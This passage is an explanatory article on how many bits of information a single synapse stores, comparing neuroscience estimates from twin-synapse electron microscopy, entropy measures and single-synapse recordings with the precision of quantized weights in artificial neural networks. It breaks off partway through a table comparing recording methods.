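# How Precise Are Synapses? Bits per Synapse Compared with Quantized Neural Networks

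## Synaptic weights, bits and quantization

A synapse is a junction through which one nerve cell influences another. Synapses differ in strength, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories largely by changing those strengths. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, use a simplified version of this arrangement. They store what they have learned in numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Neuroscientists' estimates of how much information a single synapse's strength holds range from less than one bit to about five. Engineers run artificial networks whose weights take up only a few bits each.

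The resemblance between synapses and quantized weights bears on how much computing hardware it would take to match a brain. Coarse synapses might reduce the amount needed, but hidden chemical state inside each synapse, or averaging over many synapses, might make up for the coarseness and increase it.

### Synapses and their strength

The human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, according to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing. When a nerve cell (neuron) fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down its output fibre, the axon. At a synapse, the spike may release small packets of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, usually on one of its branches, the dendrites. Some neurotransmitters, such as glutamate, make the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation),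 and others make it less likely (inhibition). About four in five synapses are excitatory.

The strength of a synapse, also called its synaptic weight, is the average effect of one incoming spike on the receiving cell. It depends on how often a spike releases transmitter, how many receptors are available, and how much current each receptor lets through. If one spike in four releases a packet of transmitter, and each packet shifts the receiving cell's voltage by 0.4 millivolts, the strength is 0.1 millivolts, even though each spike produces either 0.4 millivolts or nothing. A synapse can therefore have a precise strength and still transmit unreliably.

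Measuring strength directly is slow because an experimenter has to activate one synapse at a time and record the response. Microscope images cover hundreds of synapses at once, so many studies estimate strength from size. Most synapses in the mammalian brain are excitatory and sit on dendritic spines, as *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* explains. A spine is a small protrusion from a dendrite, with a bulb (the head) on a thin neck. The head carries the postsynaptic density, a dense patch of protein that holds the receptors. A larger head usually has a larger patch with more receptors, and faces an axon terminal with more packets of neurotransmitter ready for release. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) relies on these correlations to estimate strength from spine head volume.

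More direct evidence also links the size of a spine's head to the strength of its synapse. In *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite*, laser light released glutamate at individual spines, and spines with larger heads produced larger currents at the cell body. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* reports a relation between spine volume and synaptic strength in living animals. The review *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* says that heads also grow when a synapse undergoes long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after intense activity.

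Spine head volume is an imperfect proxy for synaptic strength. A long neck weakens the signal on its way to the cell body, so two spines with heads of the same size can affect the cell differently. Head volume also correlates much less closely with the size of the receptor-bearing patch in the cerebellum than in the cortex or the hippocampus, the region most of these studies examine. Spines carry mainly excitatory synapses, so measuring them provides little information about inhibition.

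### Weights in an artificial network

A unit in an artificial network receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weight w₁ is analogous to the strength of one synapse and sets how much the first input counts. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each chosen to reduce the network's error on examples.

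Artificial weights differ from synapses in two ways that matter for counting bits. An artificial weight can be positive or negative, so part of its precision encodes the sign, whereas an excitatory spine is excitatory whatever its size. Multiplying an input by the weight also gives the same result every time, while transmitter release at a synapse is probabilistic.

Large language models have billions of weights, and fetching them from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Ten billion weights fill 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. That saving is the main reason for storing weights at lower precision.

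### Number formats and quantization

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and a string of k bits can take 2^k different values. Weights are traditionally stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit gives the sign, eight give a power of two, and 23 give the digits, enough for about seven significant decimal figures over a very wide range. Sixteen-bit formats keep fewer digits, a smaller range, or both. A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, usually −8 to 7.

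Quantization means restricting numbers to a small set of values. *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (Gupta and Agrawal, 2020) gives the standard uniform method. With k bits, it divides the range between the smallest and largest weights into 2^k − 1 equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 2^k values that bound these steps. For example, the five weights −1.60, −0.35, 0.07, 0.51 and 1.40 span 3.00, and 4 bits allow 15 steps, so each step is 0.20. This step size is called the scale, and it is the same for all five weights. Dividing a weight by the scale and rounding gives the integer to store, and multiplying that integer by the scale gives back an approximate weight.

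| Original weight | Divided by 0.20 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.60 | −8.00 | −8 | −1.60 | 0.00 |
| −0.35 | −1.75 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 0.51 | 2.55 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.09 |
| 1.40 | 7.00 | 7 | 1.40 | 0.00 |

The average error, ignoring signs, is 0.042, and no error can exceed half a step, or 0.10. Rounding affects the network through the error in the weighted sum. If the first input is 0 and the other four are 1, the errors partly cancel, and rounding changes the sum from 1.63 to 1.60. If only the second and third inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the errors add up, and the sum changes from −0.28 to −0.40.

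One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of all the others. If the last weight were 7.40 instead of 1.40, the step would triple to 0.60, and the largest possible error would triple too. Engineers therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" network may really use 4.25 bits per weight.

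Ternary quantization is a coarser scheme that allows only a negative value, zero and a positive value, so each weight carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks* (2025) uses a common rule that sets a weight to zero unless its magnitude exceeds 0.7 times the average magnitude. In the example the threshold is 0.55, so only −1.60 and 1.40 stay nonzero.

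The values need not be evenly spaced either. Gupta and Agrawal also describe rounding to powers of two, where each level is double the one below, so small weights get finer steps than large ones. For synapses, Bartol and colleagues likewise describe "non-uniform quantization". They treat the scatter in spine size as a fixed percentage of the size, so distinguishable sizes are spaced at constant ratios.

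A network with low-precision weights can still need higher precision elsewhere in its computation. The product of two 4-bit numbers can need 8 bits, and a sum of thousands of products needs more. Many systems with 4-bit weights keep the signals between units at 16 bits. During training, a single update may be far smaller than one quantization step, so rounding would erase it. Engineers can round a finished network (post-training quantization) or include the rounding in training (quantization-aware training). In the second method, they usually keep a higher-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights, to accumulate the small updates.

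### Four meanings of "bits per synapse"

Engineers choose to store a weight in 4 bits, but researchers have to infer the number of bits for a synapse, and they use "bits per synapse" to mean at least four different quantities. A hypothetical synapse shows how much these quantities can differ.

**Distinguishable levels.** Suppose an observer can tell apart four strengths of the synapse despite the noise. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, here log₂ 4 = 2. If the observer accepts less overlap between neighbouring levels, there are fewer levels to count. The best-known estimate for synapses, the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues derived from spine heads in the rat hippocampus, is calculated this way.

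**Entropy of the observed sizes.** Synapses may not use all their levels equally. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a synapse's level, and the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of synapses at each level. If synapses have four levels, with half of them at level 1, a quarter at level 2, and an eighth each at levels 3 and 4, the entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits only if all four levels were equally common.

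*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) defines the information content of spines using size bins whose width is tied to an estimate of the random fluctuation in spine size. Some such criterion is needed because spine size varies continuously, and halving the bin width adds about one bit to the result.

**Information about past activity.** Entropy measures how varied synapse sizes are, whatever the cause. Sizes that fluctuated at random would have high entropy but carry no information about past activity. Mutual information distinguishes a record from noise because it measures how much learning one thing, such as a synapse's size, reduces uncertainty about another, such as its past activity.

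Suppose the two cells joined by the synapse have fired together either seldom or often, with equal probability. If they seldom fired together, the synapse is at level 1 with probability 3/4 and at level 2 with probability 1/4. If they often did, it is equally likely to be at any of the four levels. Averaged over the two histories, the probabilities of the four levels are still 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the overall uncertainty is still 1.75 bits. Once the history is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits for the first history and 2 bits for the second, or 1.41 bits on average. The synapse therefore carries 1.75 − 1.41 = 0.34 bits about the history. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (Fan and Mysore, 2024) applies the same measure to model networks, where the "history" is the set of patterns stored in the network.

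**Storage capacity per synapse.** Brain cells receive sums over many synapses, and a memory is useful only if those sums can retrieve it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) defines storage capacity as the information that a network can store and retrieve, divided by its number of synapses. For example, a network might connect 100 input cells to 100 output cells through 10,000 synapses and recall 20 stored patterns without error. If each output cell is on or off with equal probability, each pattern holds 100 bits, so the network retrieves 2,000 bits in total, or 0.2 bits per synapse.

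The same synapse has 2, 1.75, 0.34 or 0.2 bits, depending on the measure. Part of this order is mathematically necessary, because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of levels, and one synapse cannot carry more information about its past than its entropy. Capacity is harder to place because it also depends on the task. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) test only whether a model neuron can tell a pattern it has learned from a new one, so each pattern contributes at most one bit to the neuron's total.

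Fan and Mysore object to the division itself because it treats every synapse as equally useful and ignores what synapses encode jointly. For example, two synapses might each contain no information about a stored item on their own, even though the item can be identified from whether their levels match. Knoblauch and colleagues add that a network can store information in which cells it connects. Specifying one partner out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which measuring the synapse's size would not detect.

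### Who has compared synapses with quantized weights

Gupta and Agrawal infer from biological estimates that 4 to 7 bits per artificial weight should be enough. They cite a precision of about 4.6 bits for hippocampal synapses (the original figure is 4.7) and a biological noise level of about one part in a hundred, or 6.64 bits. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, reasons in the other direction and suggests that what engineers know about quantized networks should carry over to biological ones, though he notes that the number of synaptic states is disputed.

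Other papers mention the similarity between synapses and quantized weights in passing. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites the synapse estimates to support a mathematical model with fixed-precision weights, and *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) cites them to support a memory network with 2-bit weights. Olin-Ammentorp finds 4-bit weights similar in precision to synapses but cautions that the 4.7-bit estimate describes only the shape of a spine and leaves out the probability of release and the local chemistry.

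All of these comparisons set the number of distinguishable synaptic levels, expressed in bits, beside the width of a number format. This is reasonable up to a point, since both are logarithms of a number of possible values. But Gupta and Agrawal's inference also requires that a network of artificial weights can do with about 16 values what a network of synapses does with a similar number, and the level count alone cannot establish that.

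## Electron microscopy: how many synapse sizes can be told apart

A synapse can hold many distinct strengths only if the brain can set its strength precisely. An ideal test would give two synapses exactly the same history of activity and then compare their strengths. Bartol and colleagues realised that the brain already contains suitable pairs, because one axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite, a few thousandths of a millimetre apart. Both synapses receive every spike in the axon and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they should have nearly the same history.

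If plasticity, the process that changes synapses, were perfectly precise, these twin synapses would be the same size. Measurement errors and small differences in history also make twins differ, so the difference in their sizes is an upper limit on how imprecise plasticity is.

### Twin synapses in the rat hippocampus

To find twins, researchers have to trace axons and dendrites through a block of tissue. They cut the block into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and reconstruct the cells in three dimensions from the images. Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of CA1, a region of the hippocampus, from an adult rat. The block contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay entirely inside it. Two people measured each spine head twice, with a median error of about 1%. The block had 10 usable twin pairs, and tissue from two more rats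 had another 7.

The researchers measured the difference between twins by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If one head has a volume of 0.046 cubic micrometres and its twin 0.054, the mean is 0.050, the standard deviation is 0.004 and the CV is 0.08. The median CV of the 17 pairs was 0.083, so in a typical pair the larger head had about 18% more volume than the smaller.

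When one axon contacted spines on two different dendrites, the median CV was 0.39, and the larger head typically had more than twice the volume of the smaller. Those spines matched no better than spines paired at random, so sharing an axon is evidently not enough to make two synapses alike.

Small twins matched each other as closely as large ones did, even though small synapses release transmitter less reliably and so receive a noisier signal of the axon's activity. Twins also had similar receptor-bearing patches, numbers of transmitter packets close to the release site, and neck widths, but their neck lengths did not match well.

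However, in 8 of the 17 pairs, the two synapses shared an axon terminal as well as a history of activity, so a common supply of transmitter packets may have helped keep them alike. Bartol and colleagues excluded one group of three spines on a single terminal. The middle spine was larger than its neighbours, and they suspected that the three had competed for resources. Sharing local resources might therefore make neighbouring synapses more or less alike, regardless of their past activity.

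### From twin differences to 26 levels

The spine heads in the analysis covered a 60-fold range of volumes. To count the levels within that range, Bartol and colleagues assumed that each level is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of sizes with a CV of 0.083. Each level occupies a band that extends z standard deviations to either side of its mean. They chose z = 1.015, for which the band contains 69% of the distribution. Neighbouring means then differ by 2·CV·z, or 0.169 of the size, so each level is about 17% larger than the one below. The number of levels is the number of such steps in a 60-fold range:

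N = log(60) / log(1 + 2·CV·z) = 4.09 / 0.156 ≈ 26

The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, which is the source of the 4.7-bit figure.

The 69% threshold is a lenient convention from psychophysics, the study of perception. At this threshold, an observer who assigned every spine to the nearest level would get about three in ten wrong. Bartol and colleagues also tried a threshold of 76%, which gives 23 levels, or 4.5 bits. At 95%, the same formula gives between 14 and 15 levels, or 3.9 bits. A stricter threshold can remove almost half the levels but less than one bit, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels.

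### Sorting spines into bins

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues analyzed the same block of CA1 with a different method. They measured precision from its 10 twin pairs and the distribution of sizes from all of its complete spines, of which they counted 288.

Samavat and colleagues' median CV was 0.12, compared with Bartol and colleagues' 0.083, mostly because the two groups calculated the standard deviation differently. Bartol and colleagues' figure corresponds to dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the number of values, which is two for a pair. Samavat and colleagues divided by one less than that number, the usual correction for a small sample. For a pair, this multiplies the CV by √2, which turns 0.083 into 0.117.

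The new method sorts the spines from smallest to largest and fills one bin at a time:

1. The smallest spine opens the first bin.
2. Every spine whose CV with that first spine is below 0.12 joins it. In practice this means every spine up to about 19% larger.
3. The smallest spine left over opens the next bin, and the process repeats until no spines remain.

This produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. The 288 spines were spread unevenly among them, with 36 in the fullest bin. The entropy of the distribution was 4.1 bits, whereas 24 equally common sizes would give the maximum of 4.59 bits. A synapse with 17 equally common sizes would have about the same entropy as the measured distribution.

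The figures of 4.1 to 4.6 bits describe the whole set of 24 categories. The Salk Institute (2024), where several of the researchers work, mistakenly announced that each category held that many bits.

Samavat and colleagues consider their binning method less sensitive to outliers than the 2015 formula. An earlier study of CA1 had found a spine head of 0.55 cubic micrometres, far larger than any in the block. The 2015 formula places levels at regular intervals from the smallest spine to the largest, including sizes at which nobody has found a spine, so adding this spine raises the count to 39. The binning method creates a bin only when there is a spine to put in it, so the count rises from 24 to 25.

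The giant spine accounts for only about 6 of the 13 extra levels between the counts of 26 and 39. The count of 26 covers the twins, which span a 60-fold range, while the count of 39 covers every spine in the block. Without the giant, the spines in the block span a 163-fold range, which gives 33 levels at a CV of 0.083.

The counts of 26 and 24 are also close partly by coincidence. Samavat and colleagues used a larger CV, which lowers the count, and a wider range of spine sizes, which raises it. With the newer CV of 0.12, the 2015 formula gives about 19 levels over a 60-fold range and 23 over a 163-fold range.

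The small number of twins leaves considerable uncertainty. The standard error of the median CV was 0.046, so CVs from 0.074 to 0.166 are within one standard error of the median. Over a 60-fold range, the 2015 formula gives 29 levels (4.9 bits) for the lower CV and 14 levels (3.8 bits) for the higher one.

The median over pairs probably also understates the scatter, because two values drawn from the same Gaussian distribution are often close together by chance. Half of all such pairs have a standard deviation less than 0.67 times the true one. If the scatter is Gaussian, as the 2015 formula assumes, a median CV of 0.12 implies a true CV of about 0.18. That would give about 13 levels over a 60-fold range, or 3.7 bits.

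Making each bin one median CV wide is a choice, although Samavat and colleagues say that their method, unlike the older one, has no free parameters. This choice produces narrow bins. About half of all twin pairs differ by more than the median, so those twins cannot fall into the same bin, and a bin boundary will separate some of the closer pairs. Knowing one twin's bin would therefore identify the other's less than half the time. Doubling the bin width would lower the estimate by about one bit.

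### Fewer levels in the dentate gyrus

The twin method gives much lower counts in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that receives most of its input from the cortex. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) also tested whether the count changes when synapses strengthen. They implanted electrodes in two rats and stimulated the incoming fibres on one side of the brain with intense bursts, using the other side as a control. The response on the stimulated side grew by 34% in one rat and 48% in the other, and the researchers preserved the tissue 30 minutes after stimulation began.

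*Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed this tissue with the binning method and added tissue from two rats, preserved after two hours.

| Study and method | Condition | Twin pairs | Median CV | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromer and colleagues, 2015 formula | Control | 10 | 0.46 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
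| | 30 minutes after stimulation | 8 | 0.26 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues, bins | Control (30-minute rats) | 10 | 0.65 | 5 | 2.0 |
| | 30 minutes after stimulation | 8 | 0.37 | 10 | 3.0 |
| | Control (2-hour rats) | 18 | 0.56 | 6 | 2.05 |
| | 2 hours after stimulation | 10 | 0.42 | 8 | 2.74 |

The bits in the first two rows are logarithms of the number of levels, and those in the other rows are entropies. The CVs for the 30-minute rats differ between the studies by a factor of √2, again because of the two ways of calculating a standard deviation.

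Long-term potentiation seems to add about one bit per synapse at 30 minutes and slightly less at two hours. Part of the increase comes from a wider range of sizes. Stimulation made both small and large spines more common, and the range of spine head volumes grew from 73-fold to 236-fold. The wider range alone would have raised Bromer and colleagues' count of distinguishable sizes from 6.5 to 8.3.

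The rest of the increase, about two-thirds of a bit, depends on twins having become more alike, and the evidence for this is weak. Bromer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the CVs of stimulated and control twins, and neither did the later study. At 30 minutes, the number of levels rose from 5 to 11 in one rat but only from 4 to 5 in the other, whose twins became slightly less alike. In the two-hour group, it rose from 6 to 8 in one rat and from 5 to 9 in the other. Samavat and colleagues also removed the best-matched pair in each control group as an outlier, which can only lower the number of levels in the controls or leave it unchanged.

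In control tissue, Bromer and colleagues found a median CV of 0.46 for twins and the same value for spines paired at random. Plasticity in the dentate gyrus may be imprecise, or the twins there may not share a history of activity. Bromer and colleagues point out that the cells fire rarely, and that electrical signals from the cell body spread poorly into their dendrites. Either would weaken the link between a synapse's size and the joint activity of the two cells. The twin method cannot separate these explanations, so a low count of distinguishable sizes does not necessarily mean that the synapses can have only a few strengths.

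### An estimate from molecular noise

Karbowski and Urban could cover far more tissue because they did not use twins. They collected published measurements of spine size from mice, rats, rabbits, cats, monkeys, dolphins, humans and echidnas. Most of these included only a mean and a standard deviation, from which they calculated the entropy of three standard distributions. They had checked all three distributions against detailed human data, including thousands of spine volumes from the cortex of two people aged 40 and 85.

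They based the width of their bins on the protein actin, which forms a spine's internal scaffold. They assumed that the number of actin molecules along the spine varies at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average number. For volume, this gives a bin width of

Δx = 0.226·V^(5/6)

where V is the mean volume in cubic micrometres. The average spine head in the CA1 block had a volume of 0.031, so Δx would be 0.0125, or 40% of the mean. For a given mean, the distribution with the highest entropy is the exponential distribution, and its entropy is log₂(e·V/Δx), where e is about 2.718. In this case that is 2.75 bits. Karbowski and Urban's own estimate for spine volumes in the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

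Estimates for spine volumes and areas across species and brain regions range from 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about 4 to 10 sizes. These estimates are lower than those from CA1 twins mainly because the bins are wider. Each bin spans 40% of the mean, which is several times the scatter between twins. The bins are also all the same width, which puts most small spines in the same few bins, whereas the twin methods use narrower bins for smaller spines.

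These figures depend on a fluctuation that nobody measured. Karbowski and Urban calculated that changing their noise estimate by 50% could change the entropy by up to 40%. Their work is useful for comparing tissues, but it is weak evidence against the higher count in CA1, where the scatter was measured in actual pairs of synapses.

### Spine size and past activity

A varied set of spine sizes does not necessarily contain much information about past activity. Karbowski and Urban found that spine volumes and areas in most tissues had 90 to 100% of the highest entropy possible for their mean size. They describe this as nearly optimal for storing information, but also say that the sizes are almost as random as possible.

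Karbowski and Urban found about 4 to 5 bits of entropy in spine length, more than in spine volume. But a spine's length includes its neck, and Bartol and colleagues found that neck lengths matched poorly between twins. Much of the variation in length may therefore have little to do with the history that twins share.

The 2015 formula has a similar weakness, because it gives a substantial number of bits even when twins' sizes are unrelated. In CA1, spines on different dendrites had a median CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs, yet the formula still gives 7 levels, or 2.8 bits. It gives 2.7 bits for the dentate controls, where twins also matched no better than chance.

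A comparison of twins with random pairs gives a better idea of how much a synapse's size reveals about the history it shares with its twin. Suppose that the logarithm of a spine's size is the sum of a shared part, which twins have in common, and independent noise, and that both are Gaussian. A standard result in information theory then gives the information about the shared part:

I = ½·log₂(total variance / noise variance)

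In CA1, random pairs typically differ in volume by a factor of 2.28 and twins by a factor of 1.18. On a logarithmic scale, the first difference is about five times the second, so the variance ratio is about 25 and I is about 2.3 bits. The same calculation with Bromer and colleagues' figures gives zero bits for the dentate controls and about 0.9 bits after stimulation.

These rough numbers, from a handful of pairs, suggest that only about half of the 4.7 bits in CA1 reflects anything twin synapses have in common. That shared part may reflect local supplies as well as past activity. The comparison also depends on how closely twins match, and they match less closely in the cortex than in CA1.

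Bits per synapse do not simply add up across a brain either. Fan and Mysore found in model networks that the information a group of synapses holds about a stored pattern grows roughly as the group's size to the power of 1.1, so 16 synapses together would hold about 21 times as much as one. Karbowski and Urban treated each synapse as a separate store when they multiplied their entropies per synapse by the density of synapses to estimate that the cortex can hold 1 to 1.5 trillion bits per cubic centimetre.

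### Size as a measure of strength

These counts apply to synapse sizes, and they apply to strengths only if size and strength are closely linked. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) tested this link directly in mouse cortex by recording from pairs of connected cells, then using light and electron microscopy to find and examine every possible synapse between each pair. It found that strength rose in proportion to size.

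A linear trend supports using size as a proxy, but it is not enough for counting levels. If synapses of the same size vary by 30% in strength, a 17% difference in size does not reliably indicate a difference in strength. Bartol and colleagues cite an earlier study of cortical cells that share several synapses, which found similar release probabilities at the different contacts. The variability in that study was about ten times what Bartol and colleagues found in spine heads. The two results come from different brain regions and methods, so they do not show that counting levels by size is wrong, but twins may still match better in size than in strength.

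The error could also go the other way. In their dentate study, Samavat and colleagues suggest that twins might be more alike on a finer measure than head volume, such as the area where the release site lines up with stable receptors.

### Averaging over unreliable release

Twin synapses in CA1 closely match in size even though transmitter release is unreliable. A spike may cause release at one twin and not at the other, so their activity differs over any short period. Bartol and colleagues proposed that each synapse's size depends on its activity averaged over many spikes, and they calculated how many spikes would be needed.

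Suppose that each spike causes release with probability p, independently of the others. After n spikes, the average number of releases is np and the variance is np(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

CV = √[np(1 − p)] / np = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of spikes needed to reach a given CV:

n = (1 − p) / (p·CV²)

With p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, n is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.0069), or about 1,306 spikes. An axon that fires once a second would take almost 22 minutes to produce them.

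| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52.2 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 5.8 seconds |

These times are sensitive to the CV because it is squared in the calculation. A CV of 0.12 would require about half as many spikes, which would take about 10 minutes in the slowest case.

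Bartol and colleagues present the averaging times as lower limits because release is only one of many sources of noise. Receptors also open at random, and a small spine may have few or none of the calcium channels that influence plasticity. Rapid bursts of spikes could shorten or lengthen the averaging time, because synapses with a low release probability tend to become more reliable during a burst, while those with a high probability quickly become less reliable.

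The derivation also treats each spike as a single chance of release. The 2021 study of mouse cortex found that synapses had at least 2.7 release sites on average. If the sites act independently and each releases with probability p, a synapse with 2.7 sites needs 2.7 times fewer spikes.

Synapses contain chemistry that could average over the required times. Calcium enters a spine when its synapse is active, and CaMKII, an enzyme that helps trigger lasting changes in size, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. This makes the proposal plausible, but Bartol and colleagues inferred the averaging from the similarity of twins in tissue preserved at one moment and did not observe it. Their calculation also assumes that size follows the running average smoothly, whereas some recordings suggest that synapses change strength in all-or-none jumps.

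Because release is unreliable, one spike does not give the receiving cell enough information to identify which of 26 levels the synapse is at. If release were the only source of noise, a cell receiving input from a single synapse would need the same 145 to 1,306 spikes to estimate the synapse's average output to within 8.3%. Bartol and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable for the brain, because long-term memory needs a stable synapse but does not need every spike to convey its strength accurately, and reliable transmission might use more energy.

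## Recordings from single synapses: steps or gradual change

Electron microscopy shows each synapse at only one moment, so it can't show how a synapse changes size. A synapse might drift smoothly through all 26 sizes counted in CA1, or it might jump between just two strengths while its neighbours jump between two others. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recordings from living tissue while synapses change. The main experiments used slices of rat hippocampus and studied the synapses through which cells in the CA3 region excite cells in CA1. Some experiments showed abrupt jumps, and others showed graded change.

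### Isolating one synapse

An electrode in a brain slice usually excites many axons at once. In minimal stimulation, the experimenter lowers the current until it excites only one. *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events* (O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang, 2005) accepted a recording only if it met three conditions. Lowering the current had to make the response disappear abruptly, as it would if a single axon was no longer excited. Changing the current by 10% had to leave the average response and the failure rate the same, since a second axon would have altered both. The delay between stimulus and response also had to stay constant.

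The researchers held the CA1 cell at −70 millivolts, stimulated the axon once a second and measured the current entering the cell. They defined strength as the average over all responses, including failures.

To trigger potentiation, they raised the cell's voltage to 0 millivolts at every tenth stimulus, 40 times. To trigger long-term depression, a lasting decrease in strength, they raised it to −55 millivolts at every third stimulus, 130 times. Each protocol took about six and a half minutes, long enough to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one.

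### Jumps between two strengths

In 1998, Petersen and colleagues found that potentiation at what were probably single CA3–CA1 synapses came in all-or-none steps, and that the threshold for switching differed between synapses. O'Connor and colleagues extended this experiment to depression and tested whether the same synapse could be both potentiated and depressed.

The 37 recordings contained 21 potentiations and 12 depressions. On average, potentiation raised the current from 5.9 to 12.1 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere), and depression lowered it from 11.8 to 5.5. The synapses therefore jumped up and down between roughly the same two strengths, one about twice the other.

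The researchers located a jump by splitting each recording at the point that minimized variation around the average on each side. A single split removed 44% of the variation in recordings with plasticity, compared with 11% in five control recordings. A second split removed only another 7 percentage points, no more than it did in the controls, so one step described the data adequately.

Noise can make a slow change look sudden. O'Connor and colleagues therefore added artificial changes of known duration to real recordings and compared the results with their data. The best match was an instantaneous step, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 51 seconds. The evidence for a sudden step is weaker for depression alone, where the best match was 30 seconds and the interval extended to 116 seconds.

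A synapse that starts at an intermediate strength should be able to move either up or down, but few did. The depression protocol weakened only 1 of 7 fresh synapses, but 7 of 10 that had already been potentiated. The potentiation protocol strengthened 6 of 9 fresh synapses and all 12 that had first been through the depression protocol. Most synapses evidently began near the top or the bottom of their range, and by this test 12 of 17 began at the bottom.

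Recordings from large populations gave a similar proportion. The strongest potentiation the researchers could produce raised the population's response by 129%, and the strongest depression lowered it by 35%. If upward and downward jumps are the same size, then 129 / (129 + 35), or 79%, of the synapses started in the low state.

### A smooth curve from abrupt switches

Potentiation looks gradual when an electrode records from many synapses together, but abrupt switches at individual synapses can produce a gradual curve if they happen at different times. O'Connor and colleagues compared the timing of nine first-time potentiations and found that the jump came after 1 to 26 pairings of stimulus and raised voltage, with an average of 8.

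Suppose a cell has ten synapses, each contributing either 6 or 12 picoamperes. Eight start low and two start high, for a total of 72 picoamperes. The eight low synapses switch to high after 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 13 and 23 pairings.

| Pairings so far | Synapses switched | Total current (picoamperes) | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 84 | 117% |
| 5 | 4 | 96 | 133% |
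| 9 | 6 | 108 | 150% |
| 13 | 7 | 114 | 158% |
| 23 | 8 | 120 | 167% |

The total rises quickly and then levels off, even though no synapse has an intermediate strength. With 1,000 such synapses, each switch would change the total by less than a tenth of a percent, so the curve would look smooth.

In the real data, the cumulative count of jumps at single synapses closely followed the population curves for both potentiation and depression. This shows that jumps alone can explain the smooth curves. Gradual change at each synapse could produce the same curves, so the two explanations can only be distinguished by recording from single synapses.

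### Watching release through a microscope

Optical recording lets researchers see which synapse they are recording from. MacDougall and Fine describe their laboratory's method in *Optical Quantal Analysis* (2019). They fill a CA1 cell with a dye that brightens when it binds calcium, stimulate nearby axons, and search the dendrites until they find a spine that lights up. Each flash means that the synapse on that spine has released transmitter. They take the fraction of 20 to 25 stimuli that produce a flash as the release probability.

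The stimulus usually activates other synapses too, so the researchers find the visible synapse's contribution by subtraction. If the cell's voltage rises by an average of 2.0 millivolts when the spine flashes and 1.8 millivolts when it does not, that synapse contributes 0.2 millivolts per release.

Using this method, Enoki and colleagues concluded in 2009 that plasticity at single CA3–CA1 synapses is graded, bidirectional, and mainly on the sending side. Potentiation raised the release probability but had no significant effect on the response to each release. The result was the same in three experiments where flashes and electrical responses matched on every trial, which indicates that the stimulus activated only the visible synapse.

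A change in release probability could explain the jumps that O'Connor and colleagues recorded. Their measure of strength included failures, so a rise in release probability from 0.35 to 0.70 would by itself double the measured strength. The disagreement is over whether the change is graded, and the optical evidence on this question has limited precision. With 25 trials and a true release probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.09, so two synapses that had both switched to exactly 0.7 could easily yield estimates of 0.6 and 0.8.

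The optical method is also slow. When searching for spines, the laboratory delivers one stimulus every 10 to 20 seconds, and at that rate 25 trials take four to eight minutes. A jump that lasted under a minute would therefore be hard to distinguish from a drift.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two methods differ in several respects besides the way they measure strength.

| | O'Connor and colleagues | Optical method of MacDougall and Fine |
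|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Rats aged 13–21 days | Rats aged 2–3 weeks, or cultured slices |
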